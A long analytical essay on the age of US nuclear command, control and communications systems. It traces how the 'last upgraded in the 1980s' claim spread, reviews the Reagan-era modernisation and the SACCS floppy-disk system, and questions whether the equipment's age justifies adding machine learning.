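# The ageing of US nuclear command systems and the case for modernising them with machine learning

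## What nuclear command and control does, and how its age became an argument

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of facilities, equipment, procedures and people through which the US president directs the country's nuclear forces. It includes satellites that watch for missile launches, ground radars, fixed and airborne command posts, telephone lines, radio transmitters, and the receivers in missile launch centres, submarines and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250 separate systems. Most of them serve ordinary military operations as well as nuclear ones. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a "patchwork" that grew piece by piece from the Arctic radar line of the 1950s.

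Much of this equipment is old, and officials cite its age as a reason to rebuild it. Some analysts also want the rebuilt system to include machine learning, which is software whose behaviour is fitted to data rather than written as rules by programmers. Whether the case for rebuilding also supports adding machine learning depends a good deal on what the system has to do.

### From a sensor to a launch crew

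The Pentagon divides nuclear command and control into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. It lists them in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters.

Planning and force management go on all the time. Planning means choosing targets and matching weapons to them. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear forces, nominates targets together with the regional commands. The Defense Intelligence Agency assesses how well each target would withstand a nuclear explosion, and planners then assign particular forces, so that the president has prepared options. Force management means training, deploying, maintaining and supplying crews and weapons, and reporting which are currently ready.

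Now suppose that a missile leaves its silo on the other side of the world, with about half an hour to fly. Situation monitoring covers everything from the first sensor report to the judgement that an attack is or is not under way. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket motor within minutes, and ground radars pick up the missile later, along the middle of its path. A network called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment handles these reports in four steps:

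1. Surveillance: the sensor sites detect the event, identify it and report it.
2. Correlation: processing centres combine the reports with one another and with intelligence.
3. Warning: staff read automated displays and speak to the sensor sites to check that the report is valid.
4. Assessment: the commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace defence command, judges whether North America is under attack.

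The staff want agreement between two independent sensors that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar, because a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause a false reading in the other. This practice is called dual phenomenology.

Decision-making starts when the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff receive the assessment on an emergency conference call. Advisers brief the president on what each option would probably achieve and on its diplomatic and legal consequences. The president, who alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, may also consult allies if there is time.

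If the president gives the order, the remaining step is force direction, which also covers any order to stop. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon sends out an authenticated "emergency action message". If that centre has been destroyed, STRATCOM's operations centre in Nebraska or one of two types of command aircraft can send the message instead. It can travel by landline, satellite or very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater far enough to reach a submerged submarine. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers confirm that the order is authentic and turn their keys together.

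The five functions are distinct on paper, but Cortino and Murphy point out that in a crisis they would blur together as people worked under time pressure with conflicting reports. The Pentagon therefore keeps two layers of equipment, an everyday one and a smaller set of hardened links, the "thin line", which has to connect the president to the forces throughout a nuclear attack. Engineers have to keep the thin line working while they replace its parts.

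### Always and never

Two requirements govern the design of nuclear command and control. Positive control means ensuring that the forces will always carry out a valid presidential order, even after a nuclear strike on the country. Negative control means ensuring that nobody can ever launch or detonate a weapon without such an order, whether by accident, by theft, through a forged message or on a crew's own initiative.

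The two goals conflict because most measures that help one weaken the other. A coded lock on a weapon stops a rogue crew from using it, but the lock could also fail when a real order comes. Equipment aboard the Navy's E-6B aircraft provides a backup route for the launch order, letting a crew fire Minuteman missiles by radio if the ground centres are destroyed, but it also gives designers another point of access to secure. Anything that shortens the time between a sensor warning and a launch order helps if the attack is real and does harm if the alarm is false.

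A replacement can improve positive control by being faster and better connected than the old equipment, but its failures are less familiar, which is a problem for negative control.

### How the claim about age spread

General John Hyten, who then led STRATCOM, testified on 8 March 2017 at the hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Military Assessment of Nuclear Deterrence Requirements* (2017). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear C3 Upgrade Tops Modernization Priority List*, he called the command and control system "robust, resilient, and ancient", and "ancient" was the word that stuck. He said that parts of the system dated from the 1960s and had gone through several life extensions, and that updating it was "my biggest concern". He was worried about the coming ten years, when he expected it to grow fragile. His written statement for the hearing, *Military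 Assessment of Nuclear Weapons Requirements* (Hyten, 2017), described STRATCOM's primary mission as detecting and deterring strategic attack. The magazine quoted the statement's warning that any delay to modernisation would open a "capability gap".

In January 2018 a draft of the Trump administration's nuclear policy leaked. Government Executive's *Nuclear Command Network Would See Comprehensive Upgrade Under Trump Plan* reported from the draft that the network had gone "nearly three decades" without a large upgrade yet remained "survivable and effective". The final text, the Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), describes NC3 as a legacy of the Cold War, "last comprehensively updated almost three decades ago". That passage does not mention the 1980s, name the update or cite a source for it. A summary sheet of the review from the department does use the phrase "last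 modernized in the 1980s", but to describe missiles, submarines and bombers. SpaceNews, covering the review in the week of its release, wrote of networks that had been on the cutting edge in the 1970s.

The version that most later writers repeat appeared in February 2019. In *Modernizing U.S. Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Deptula, LaPlante and Haddick (2019) stated that the architecture "received its last major upgrade in the 1980s", but gave no source. They later wrote that three decades had passed since the last comprehensive modernisation, citing a single page of the 2018 review that gives the interval as "almost three decades". A few pages after that, they gave it as "over three decades".

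The claim then returned to government. The Department of Defense's 2020 handbook chapter quotes Hyten, with the date 5 November 2018, on the need to modernise a "three-decade old" system. The report by Deptula and colleagues presents almost the same sentence as its own prose, with an endnote to an email interview with Hyten on that day. Either they used Hyten's wording without quotation marks, or the handbook's compilers used theirs and credited it to him. Either way, the Pentagon was citing wording that had already appeared in an outside report based partly on Pentagon sources. Think-tank papers also rely on one another and on shared sources. Larsen (2020), in a profile of the US system, refers readers to the 2019 report for a short history. Cortino and Murphy build on Larsen's profile and repeat the 1980s date, for which they cite Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* (2013). Deptula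 and colleagues had used the same pages of Schlosser for their own account of the Reagan years.

The date is still plausible. The Reagan administration carried out a large NC3 programme, and a programme that ended around 1989 fits "almost three decades" in early 2018. But the many repetitions of the claim are not independent confirmations, and the claim depends heavily on the word "comprehensively", because individual parts of the system are much newer. The Congressional Research Service dates the first launch of the current protected communications satellites to 2010 and the start of deployment of the current missile-warning satellites to 2011.

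The people who made the case also had something to gain from it. Hyten was speaking to a committee that authorises military spending, about a system on which his own command depended. David Deptula is a retired Air Force lieutenant general and dean of the Mitchell Institute, an affiliate of the Air Force Association, whose successor publishes the magazine that reported Hyten's testimony. William LaPlante had been the Air Force's head of acquisition until 2015 and by 2019 was a senior vice president of MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the government. Robert Haddick, a former Marine officer, was a visiting fellow at Mitchell. By their report's figures, the Air Force owned about 75 percent of NC3 and spent some $4 billion a year on it. MITRE had developed one of NC3's ancestors, the SAGE air defence network of the 1950s, and the report repeats Hyten's view that securing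 the new system would need federally funded research companies, a category that includes MITRE. The report was open about its purpose, which was to explain why Congress and the public should support modernisation. Its authors also knew the system far better than most outsiders can, since so much of it is classified. It seems fair to trust their account of what the equipment is and to be more cautious about the adjectives they use to describe it.

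### The argument in six steps

Few writers set out the whole path from old equipment to machine learning. Put together from the sources that argue parts of it, it runs like this:

1. Parts and skills run out. Deptula and colleagues report growing difficulty in finding spares for aged components, and the people who understand old equipment retire. General David Goldfein, then the Air Force's chief of staff, called the network "reliable but fragile".
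2. The threats have changed. The designers of the present system had Soviet ballistic missiles in mind. Since then China has tested a missile that reached the height of the warning and communications satellites (in 2013), states have developed cyber weapons, and US planners have come to expect that an adversary might use a few nuclear weapons in a regional war.
3. New weapons must connect to old networks. A new submarine, bomber, cruise missile and land-based missile are all on order, and each will have to receive the president's messages.
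4. Replacement makes the system digital. New equipment uses internet protocols, the common rules by which modern networks exchange data, and the Pentagon requires modern NC3 systems to be able to run on internet-like networks.
5. Digital systems produce more data than people can handle in time. Sensors multiply, their output flows together, and the minutes available for a decision do not increase.
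6. So machine learning is needed, to sort the data, pick out what matters and propose responses.

Worn-out parts, changed threats and new weapons (steps 1 to 3) are reasons to replace equipment. If nobody makes spare parts for a receiver, it needs to be replaced, but the replacement does not have to use machine learning. Machine learning is part of the argument only in steps 5 and 6.

The early steps differ in strength. Deptula and colleagues warn in their summary that linking the new weapons to the old networks "will likely entail dangerous risks". The body of their report is milder. It says that little is public about how the new weapons will communicate, that it is reasonable to assume they will do so as their predecessors did, and that the networks would need upgrades if they did not. Step 4 describes a drawback as much as a benefit. The old system is hard to hack because it is closed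 and predates the internet. "If you want a cyber-secure system, build it in the 1960s," Hyten told an interviewer in 2018. Digital replacement introduces some of the cyber threats that step 2 gives as a reason for replacement.

Step 5 predates the ageing equipment. In the 1950s American planners had too many reports from radars and aircraft to organise and too little time to do it, so they turned to SAGE. Its 24 direction centres each had two IBM computers, with about 25,000 vacuum tubes apiece, which followed written rules to sort the data for officers who decided whether to fire. Getting from step 5 to step 6 also requires showing that written rules are no longer adequate for a given task and that software fitted to data works better, with an error rate low enough for negative control.

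Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) leap most directly from age to AI in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer that the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published with funding from the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy. They ask where in the system AI is most likely to enter "out of necessity". They answer that such openings exist throughout, that most of the infrastructure is a "Cold War relic", and that modernisation is therefore "a key opportunity to integrate AI throughout NC3". That may well be so, but the age of the equipment creates only an opportunity to add AI, not a need for it. If the Pentagon is replacing a system anyway, adding new functions then is cheaper than adding them later. Saltini and colleagues offer separate grounds for steps 5 and 6, arguing that people cannot route messages through a network under attack at machine speed and that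 AI could combine readings from many sensors faster than present methods do. Those claims concern workload and would apply equally to equipment installed last year. They also list what is already automatic, including threat assessment from sensor data, reports on the readiness of forces and the drafting of emergency messages, so the system already does a good deal at machine speed without the change they recommend.

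The Department of Defense was more reserved in its 2018 review. Under the heading of decision support, it promised only to keep adapting new technologies "for information display and data analysis", and it did not mention AI or machine learning there.

### Four ways to modernise

"Modernisation" covers four kinds of work, and the argument from age applies to some more than others. Life extension means repairing an old system or renewing some of its parts without changing its design, as the Navy is doing to keep the E-6B flying until 2038. Like-for-like replacement means buying new equipment to do the same job in the same place, as when the Air Force orders a new airborne command post to succeed the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 from the 1970s. Redesign changes both the parts and how they are arranged and connected. The fourth kind leaves the old equipment in place and adds software that sorts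 or presents its output differently.

Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, calls for both repair and redesign. The first priority is to fix the legacy system, including the thin line, because the Cold War scenarios it was built for remain possible. The second is to develop a new concept and architecture for "modern" nuclear conflict and field it over 10 to 15 years. Harvey argues for the redesign because a president today would need more, and more varied, information than a Cold War president did, a need that would remain even if every component were new. Larsen expects that in twenty years the system may bear little resemblance to the present one.

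A pure life extension does not include machine learning, because it leaves the design unchanged. A like-for-like replacement or a redesign may or may not include it. The software layer is unusual because it reverses the order of the six steps. Saltini and colleagues write of adding advanced AI "to sustain legacy technologies", which would use the new software to keep the old equipment and postpone its replacement.

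## The upgrade of the 1980s and what is still that old

When officials date the last overhaul of nuclear command and control to the 1980s, they mean a programme that Jimmy Carter's administration began and Ronald Reagan's expanded. The case for it rested on improved Soviet weapons and a new American strategy, and had little to do with worn-out equipment.

### The weakest link

In early 1979 William Perry, then the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told the House Armed Services Committee that command and control was "perhaps the weakest link in our strategic forces today". The reference to the hearing comes from *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications*, a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) study by Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard (1981). Larsen (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, dates the remark to about 1970 but cites Deptula and colleagues,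 who date it to 1979. The later date is more plausible because a decade of Soviet missile-building had by then made old weaknesses worse.

One of these was the small number of sites. Hamre and colleagues counted 13 warning radars, 3 national command centres, 15 command posts for the commanders of nuclear forces and 8 large very-low-frequency transmitters. That makes 39 installations, against thousands of Soviet warheads. The working total was probably lower, since the 13 radars included five coastal ones that newer radars had just replaced. The danger was well known. In January 1961, according to Deptula and colleagues, Robert McNamara was told in his first week as defence secretary that 35 Soviet missiles would have a 90 percent chance of killing the country's leaders and destroying its nuclear command system. By 1981 Soviet missiles were so accurate that hardly any fixed site was likely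 to survive a direct attack. The Pentagon had also been merging functions into fewer and fewer installations to save money.

Satellites were at some risk too. The Soviet Union had tested anti-satellite weapons in the late 1960s and resumed testing after a pause. Experts disagreed about how good the weapons were, and Deptula and colleagues describe them as a threat to satellites in low orbit. The three missile-warning satellites were much higher, at about 21,000 nautical miles.

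Warning time was shorter than the flight time of the missiles. A submarine-launched missile could arrive in 15 minutes or less, half the time a land-based one took. In that time, crews had to detect and confirm the launch, get the bombers and command aircraft off the ground, and send out any order. The president had only the remaining minutes to decide how to respond. False alarms in 1979 and 1980 had shown how easily doubtful data could use up those minutes.

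A nuclear explosion over the United States would also produce an electromagnetic pulse, a sharp burst of energy that can disrupt or burn out electronics. Digital circuits are especially vulnerable because they run on very low voltages. The military had been moving to digital equipment for years, so a much larger share of the system was vulnerable in 1981 than in 1961. Engineers knew how to shield equipment but had shielded only a small fraction of the system, mostly the newest part. Modernisation has since created cyber risks as well.

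Long-distance high-frequency radio signals bounce off the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles high in the atmosphere, and nuclear explosions could disturb that layer enough to black out the signals for hours. The Soviet Union could also jam transmissions, with special military units for the purpose and long practice on Voice of America broadcasts. Most links to the nuclear forces worked reliably in only one direction, so a commander might send an order without learning who was left to carry it out.

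### Planning for a longer war

Hamre and colleagues described the system as old because its basic structure dated from the 1960s. They argued that its designers had prepared for a different war. Planners then expected a few massive exchanges, over in hours, so command and control had to survive just long enough to pass on the president's order to retaliate.

Carter's advisers came to doubt this was enough. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, visited the NORAD warning centre in August 1978 and told Carter that command and control needed significant improvement. An exercise called Nifty Nugget that October added to the worry, according to the State Department's history of the period. In July 1980 Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which set out how the United States would use nuclear weapons if deterrence failed. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture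 during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) describes how William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wanted commanders to be able to "look-shoot-look", meaning they would strike, see what they had hit, and then decide what to strike next.

Fighting in that way places much heavier demands on command and control than a single retaliatory strike. Commanders need sensors that show which targets are still standing, staff who can write new plans quickly, and communications that still work after the first exchange. They also need weapons held in reserve and a way to reach them after a long wait. Carter's PD-59 kept the pre-planned attack options that Odom disliked, but it called for planning at short notice, a reserve of the most survivable forces, and sturdier communications.

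In *Countervailing Strategy Demands Revision of Strategic Force Acquisition Plans* (1981), Congress's auditors at GAO found that the existing missiles, submarines and bombers had not been built for the strategy of the 1970s, and that programmes already approved would meet only some of its requirements.

Reagan took the same position with more urgency. The White House's *Strategic Forces Modernization Program* (1981), a secret directive of 1 October 1981 also known as NSDD-12, had five parts: communications, bombers, submarine missiles, defences and a new land-based missile. Communications came first as the "highest priority element". The directive called for command systems that could keep working before, during and after a nuclear attack, and stated, "We do not have such systems now." Reagan announced the programme the next day in a speech held by the Reagan Library (1981). He mentioned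 communications after the weapons but called them "just as important". Eighteen months later, the White House's *Strategic Forces Modernization Program Changes* (1983) still described them as "a first priority".

A second White House directive of October 1981, NSDD-13 (*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*), replaced PD-59. Under it, the United States and its allies "must prevail" if nuclear war came, and command systems had to be flexible and durable enough for a nuclear war "of indefinite duration". Reagan also wanted regular exercises, with the president or defence secretary taking part twice a year.

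Secondary sources give different dates for NSDD-13. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) gives 1982 in the text and 13 October 1981 in a footnote. The Federation of American Scientists, which published Hays's paper, gives 19 October 1981 in its list of Reagan's directives, as does the Reagan Library's file list, *NSDD-13* (2011). 19 October 1981 is the safest choice, because the directive calls for a master plan by 1 February 1982, which rules out almost all of 1982, and the "13" in Hays's footnote may have been copied by mistake from the directive's number.

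The need for a new command system depended on the kind of war the country was preparing for. In the same month as the two directives, Hamre and colleagues wrote that recent repairs seemed to have made the existing system capable of a prompt, massive response. If Congress thought that was enough to deter an attack, they wrote, further investment might be unnecessary. Their view is compatible with that of the White House, which was judging the system by the demands of a war lasting weeks or months.

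The military had also planned less for a longer war than the directives suggest. Burr found that the officers in Omaha who wrote the war plan followed presidential guidance loosely at best. Options that were supposed to spare cities would have destroyed them, and every option was a large attack. Pentagon civilians gained some control over the plan only in the mid-1980s. For several years, then, the government bought communications for a flexible war while its planners still prepared for an all-out one. Carter's advisers also made a better argument for endurance. If an enemy could knock out the command system at the start of a war, it would be tempted to try, whatever the US war plan was.

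### Speed against endurance

The new strategy required the system to respond well to a surprise attack, with precise information about the attack's size and targets, and to keep working for weeks or months afterwards. Hamre and colleagues argued that the same purchases could not serve both aims.

Responding well required better radars, more capable command aircraft and two-way links. The Air Force wanted to replace the EC-135, the converted Boeing airliner that served as Strategic Air Command's flying command post, with the larger E-4B. The E-4B could carry 45 people instead of 20 and had room for far more computing. The extra staff would work out which American forces had survived and give them new targets during the battle. As with SAGE in the 1950s, the Air Force planned to use more computers to handle too much information in too little time, but this time it also planned a bigger crew.

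Hamre and colleagues doubted that this would achieve much. Better sensors would give the president more information but no more time, because the missiles' flight time set the limit. Being able to change the war plan would also be of little use if the president was dead and nobody had yet found the successor.

The need to keep command posts working long after a nuclear attack was a reason to use trucks. Command aircraft need runways, fuel and elaborate maintenance, and might have none of these after an attack. The alternative was to put command posts and radios in vans, keep some of them moving at random and in secret, and let them take over as the aircraft were forced to land. A van is hard to find, but it can do less than a Boeing 747 because it cannot hold as much equipment or as many staff.

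The CBO priced the choices over ten years, in 1982 dollars and including running costs:

| Choice | Cost, 1982 to 1991 |
|---|---|
| Continue existing plans | $13.9 billion |
| Improve response to a surprise attack | $16.3 billion |
| Improve endurance | $15.7 billion |
| Do both | $17.8 billion |

These estimates are for Congress's options. They were made before the Pentagon had released details of its own plan, and they leave out one classified sensor programme. Doing both would have cost an estimated $9.7 billion in the first five years, when the CBO expected spending on all nuclear forces to exceed $130 billion. Reagan chose to pursue both aims, according to Deptula and colleagues, though NSDD-12 required the money to come from defence budgets already planned.

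Consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1982, so the $17.8 billion would be over $50 billion today. The Congressional Research Service reports a CBO estimate of $154 billion for 2025 to 2034. The two figures may not cover the same equipment, but the present programme looks much larger than the one it is meant to replace.

### What the programme bought

To improve early warning, the Pentagon developed mobile ground stations for the satellites, so that losing a fixed station would not cut off their data. It improved the radar at Thule in Greenland and built another in Texas facing south, where coverage of submarine launches was weak. It also put sensors on the new Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites to detect nuclear explosions anywhere in the world, so that commanders would know which American bases had been hit and which Soviet targets had not. In 1981, the House Armed Services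 Committee had recommended cancelling GPS.

Hays names two large investments in communications. One, the Ground Wave Emergency Network (GWEN), was a chain of radio towers that sent low-frequency signals along the earth's surface. Because the signals did not bounce off the ionosphere, a nuclear explosion would not black them out as it would ordinary long-distance radio.

The other was Milstar, a set of protected communications satellites, which followed a long argument about how satellites could survive a war. The Air Force had asked for four special satellites about 110,000 nautical miles up, where they would be hard to reach. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, preferred to put small relays on dozens of satellites built for other purposes, so that no single loss would matter much. Congress turned down the Air Force's plan three years in a row. By 1981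 the Pentagon was considering the kind of satellite that Milstar became, a large one in a lower, geosynchronous orbit that would serve many kinds of forces at extremely high frequencies, which are hard to jam. Hamre and colleagues thought this the worst of the three options because it would cost as much as the Air Force's design and be much easier to attack.

The Navy received new land-based antennas for reaching submerged submarines. The Pentagon renovated the command centres at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska and at the alternate national centre, a bunker in the mountains north of Washington. It put command posts into tractor-trailers and protected more equipment against electromagnetic pulse. The Air Force converted its older E-4A aircraft to the E-4B standard, with shielding, satellite terminals and a more powerful transmitter. It had wanted six E-4Bs but ended up with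 four. The vice president took on a much larger role in planning for nuclear war, which partly answered the objection that new equipment is useless without a president to give orders.

The work went on for most of the decade. The Federation of American Scientists lists another directive on strategic modernisation in July 1985 and one on nuclear command and control in August 1987.

### Why nothing like it followed

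The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the long nuclear war the programme had prepared for became hard to imagine. President George H. W. Bush withdrew most of the short-range nuclear weapons based abroad, which left fewer forces to control. Strategic Air Command closed in 1992 and STRATCOM took over its duties. After three decades, the Air Force stopped keeping its Looking Glass command post in the air around the clock, although the Navy's E-6B still performs the mission. The Air Force abandoned GWEN unfinished in the 1990s, and later dismantled the Texas radar and moved its working faces to Alaska. In 2004 the Navy shut down the extremely-low-frequency transmitters in Wisconsin and Michigan that it had built to reach submarines.

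Larsen describes what came next as more than twenty years of neglect. Senior officials did pay little attention, but the description fits the equipment less well. During those years the Air Force launched Milstar and developed its successor, and the Navy rebuilt its command aircraft. Each purchase had a sound reason, but there was no programme for the system as a whole. By Larsen's own account, the Air Force added something new each time it identified a need, and ended up with a "spaghetti bowl" of networks that often worked independently.

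The conditions that had led to Reagan's programme were also gone. No rival was improving its missiles as fast as the Soviet Union had, and no new strategy required more capable command and control. Interest returned after the Air Force mishandled nuclear weapons in 2007 and 2008, and by then much of the 1980s equipment was twenty years old.

### How old the parts are

The claim that NC3 had its last major upgrade in the 1980s can be checked against individual components.

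| Component | First fielded | Last major change | Planned successor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and England | Work began in 1957 and ended in 1967 | Digital processing, added in stages | None named; periodic upgrades | Hays |
| PAVE PAWS radars in Massachusetts and California | By 1980 | Digital processing, added in stages | None named; periodic upgrades | Deptula and colleagues; Hays |
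| PARCS radar in North Dakota | 1970s, for a missile defence system | Conversion to missile warning, by 1981 | None named; periodic upgrades | Hamre and colleagues |
| Defense Support Program warning satellites | 1970 | Replacement began in 2011 | SBIRS | Deptula and colleagues |
| Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) warning satellites | 2011 | Still the current model | Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared | Congressional Research Service |
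| Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) communications satellites | 2010 | Still the current model | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | Congressional Research Service |
| Command-post terminals for AEHF | Nearly all in place by early 2024 | New | None named | Congressional Research Service |
| Nuclear explosion sensors on GPS satellites | 1980s | New sensors on newer satellites | Later GPS satellites | Deptula and colleagues |
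| E-4B command aircraft | 1970s, as the E-4A | Conversion to the B model, 1980s | E-4C | Congressional Research Service; Hamre and colleagues |
| E-6B command and relay aircraft | 1989, as the E-6A | Conversion to the B model, 1998 to 2003 | E-130J for the submarine link; Looking Glass successor undecided | Congressional Research Service; Deptula and colleagues |

The Air Force designed Milstar, the constellation that AEHF replaced, in the 1980s, but the first satellite did not reach orbit until February 1994. The Congressional Research Service's description of it as "from the 1980s" therefore fits only its design. The Navy received the E-6A in 1989. Hays says the Navy moved its submarine relay mission to that aircraft in 1998, but that is the year of the first B model. Deptula and colleagues say the whole fleet had changed over to the B model by 2003.

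Five of the ten components were in service before Reagan took office, two date from the 1980s and three from 2010 or later. The claim is therefore wrong if it refers to individual parts, because some are older than the 1980s upgrade and others are a generation younger. The list also omits the Minuteman launch centres, which date from the 1960s.

The claim is more accurate as a description of the design, meaning how the parts are arranged and what each is for. A warning in 1981 would have passed from satellite to radar to NORAD to the president, and the order would have gone out by several routes, just as it would today. Most new equipment has filled an existing role, as SBIRS did when it took over from the Defense Support Program. The Navy's relay aircraft in 1981 was a modified C-130 transport, and so is the one now on order.

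Hamre and colleagues dated that design to the 1960s, and Reagan's programme strengthened it without replacing it. "Last upgraded in the 1980s" therefore refers to the last programme to cover the whole system. The design is about twenty years older than that programme, and the parts date from the 1960s to the 2020s.

A like-for-like replacement is enough to fix an old part, but new parts may not fix an old design, which fails when something its designers assumed stops being true. The SBIRS and AEHF satellites are among the newest parts of the system, but the main ones are in geosynchronous orbit, which Cold War planners treated as practically out of reach. Planners have not been able to assume that since China's 2013 test. Replacing each satellite with a better one in the same orbit would leave this weakness in place. Spreading the work over many satellites would change the design, and is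 close to what the Defense Science Board was recommending before 1981.

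## The floppy disks of the Strategic Automated Command and Control System

The best-known piece of old equipment in NC3 is the 8-inch floppy disk. Until 2019 the Air Force used these disks in the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), a network that carries messages to nuclear forces. The television programme *60 Minutes* made them famous in 2014. GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016), a survey of old federal computer systems, brought them back into the news.

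### What the system does

SACCS carries emergency action messages from STRATCOM, in Nebraska, to missile crews and to bomber and tanker units. It also carries other orders to the forces and their readiness reports. The trade site Airforce Technology counted 93 active nodes around the country, and GAO counted 175 users. Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye* includes submarines among the forces SACCS serves, but the Air Force's own list does not.

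The US Air Force budget request *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications* (2019) calls SACCS the "primary non-survivable" means of passing these messages. SACCS therefore belongs to the everyday layer of NC3, not the hardened thin line. A breakdown in peacetime would be serious, but it would not by itself cut the president off from the forces.

GAO gave the system's age as 53 years, counting from 1963. Its IBM Series/1 computer and floppy disks both date from the 1970s, so the Air Force must have replaced the original equipment at least once. GAO warned that a system's parts could be newer than the age an agency reported. Compass, a Pentagon planning tool also on GAO's list, was reported as 52 years old but ran on a 2008 version of Windows. Task & Purpose confused the age of the system with the age of its disks when it wrote in 2019 that the military had used 8-inch floppy disks for more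 than 50 years, which is longer than the disks had existed.

### How equipment becomes obsolete

When manufacturers stop making a component, its owner has only a fixed stock of spares. In *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications* (2015), the US Air Force gave this as its reason for starting a replacement programme. It wrote that some SACCS equipment was "no longer repairable" and that the system might stop working once the spares ran out.

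Technicians can make the stock of parts last longer by repairing components they would otherwise throw away. *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* described this work at Offutt Air Force Base in October 2019. If a circuit board fails in a newer machine, a technician usually discards it and plugs in another. On SACCS, a technician may spend hours at a microscope replacing a single copper wire in the board.

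Few people can make these repairs. Most of the young airmen who maintain SACCS trained on modern networks and would need years to match the repair shop's civilians, some of whom have more than a decade of experience. The Air Force therefore has the airmen find the faulty component and hand it to a civilian. This arrangement depends on the civilians staying. At the Social Security Administration, most of the people who had written the old benefits software were ready to retire, and GAO found that managers had rehired retirees to maintain it.

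The programming language is another difficulty. GAO reported that SACCS was written in assembly language, which consists of low-level instructions specific to one make of computer. Such programs run fast and use little memory, but they are hard to maintain and typically will not run on another make. Replacing the computer may therefore mean rewriting the programs too, although the Treasury kept its code when it moved its assembly-language tax records to a newer IBM mainframe. At Offutt, Insinna found Air Force programmers constantly rewriting SACCS software, mostly the parts that missile crews and other users see, so some of the software is much newer than the hardware.

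It is hard to tell from the budget documents how quickly all this will bring the system down. The Air Force used almost the same words about unrepairable equipment in 2015 and 2019. They appear again in HigherGov's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*, a commercial summary of the request that the Air Force published in June 2025. The statement can be true of some components while technicians go on repairing others. But the Air Force has given this warning for ten years while the system has kept working, and the warning is part of a request for money.

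The evidence on cost is even thinner. GAO argued that old systems may cost more each year as agencies pay extra for scarce parts and skills. Its profile of SACCS gives funding of $5.6 million for fiscal 2016. This is almost certainly not the annual cost of upkeep, because the Air Force had requested nearly the same total that year to begin developing the replacement ($5.3 million) and buy equipment ($0.2 million). The Air Force listed spares and repair parts separately, at about $1 million in 2016, and expected that amount to fall slightly by 2020. None of these figures shows the cost of running SACCS rising.

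GAO's case is stronger for the government as a whole. Agencies were spending about 75 percent of their annual technology budget of more than $80 billion on running existing systems, which left less money to replace them. That share had grown, and spending on development and modernisation had fallen by $7.3 billion between 2010 and 2017.

### What the Air Force replaced

In June 2019 the 595th Strategic Communications Squadron, which runs SACCS, replaced the floppy disks with what its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, called a "highly secure solid state digital storage solution". According to GAO, an 8-inch disk held 80 kilobytes, enough for roughly 13,000 words of plain text. In its budget requests, the Air Force had written about spares, failure rates and security but had not complained about capacity.

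Even this small change took a long time. Officials had told GAO that they would replace the disks with secure digital cards, the kind used in cameras, by September 2017. Before that, Airforce Technology had reported a $6.1 million contract for the defence company ITT Exelis to put modern data storage into SACCS within nine months. The contract must date from the spring of 2015 or earlier, because another company bought Exelis that spring. If it was for the same job, work planned for nine months took at least four years.

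The change of disks extended the life of the Series/1 computer, which stayed in use. Oakes's *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home*, an Air Force press article from Rossi's time in command, reported that the machine had been running without interruption in the same spot for over 40 years and that builders had just started on a new data centre to house it.

The full replacement has gone less well. In 2015 the Air Force planned to renew the processors that relay messages and then the users' terminals, finishing by the end of fiscal 2020. GAO considered SACCS one of the better-planned cases in its survey because the Pentagon had given dates and a price of about $60 million, while agencies had only vague plans for five of the ten oldest systems. By February 2019 completion had slipped to late fiscal 2023, and the Air Force now planned to replace all the network's components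 with a message-forwarding system from the Navy. It expected to finish the preliminary stage, technology maturation and risk reduction, by mid-2019.

Six years later the programme was still in that stage, according to HigherGov's summary. The Air Force planned to deliver the new system in instalments up to fiscal 2030 and requested $24.1 million for fiscal 2026. Its plans for 2025 and 2026 included work on the mainframe, the network's nodes and the links between them, so the old core was evidently still a problem.

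Congress provided about $163 million for development under this budget line between fiscal 2016 and 2025. The replacement has probably cost a good deal more than the $60 million estimate, although the two figures are not directly comparable because the line also pays for other work, including about $15 million for studies of the wider NC3 architecture. In 2019 the Air Force expected development spending to fall to $2.5 million by 2023, when the work would be nearly done, but it spent $17.9 million that year.

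### Whether age protects the system

Some officials responsible for SACCS have defended its age. FedTech (2016) reported the Pentagon's argument that the old technology behind the floppy disks kept the system isolated. "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address," Rossi told Insinna three years later. Hyten's advice to build a cyber-secure system in the 1960s rests on the same idea.

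SACCS uses time-division multiplexing, in which several streams of data share a line by taking turns in fixed time slots. Engineers set up each connection in advance between known points, whereas internet protocols identify each device on a network by a number called an IP address. To interfere with a SACCS message, an outsider would generally have to reach the line or the equipment at one of its ends, and then understand machines that hardly anyone still uses.

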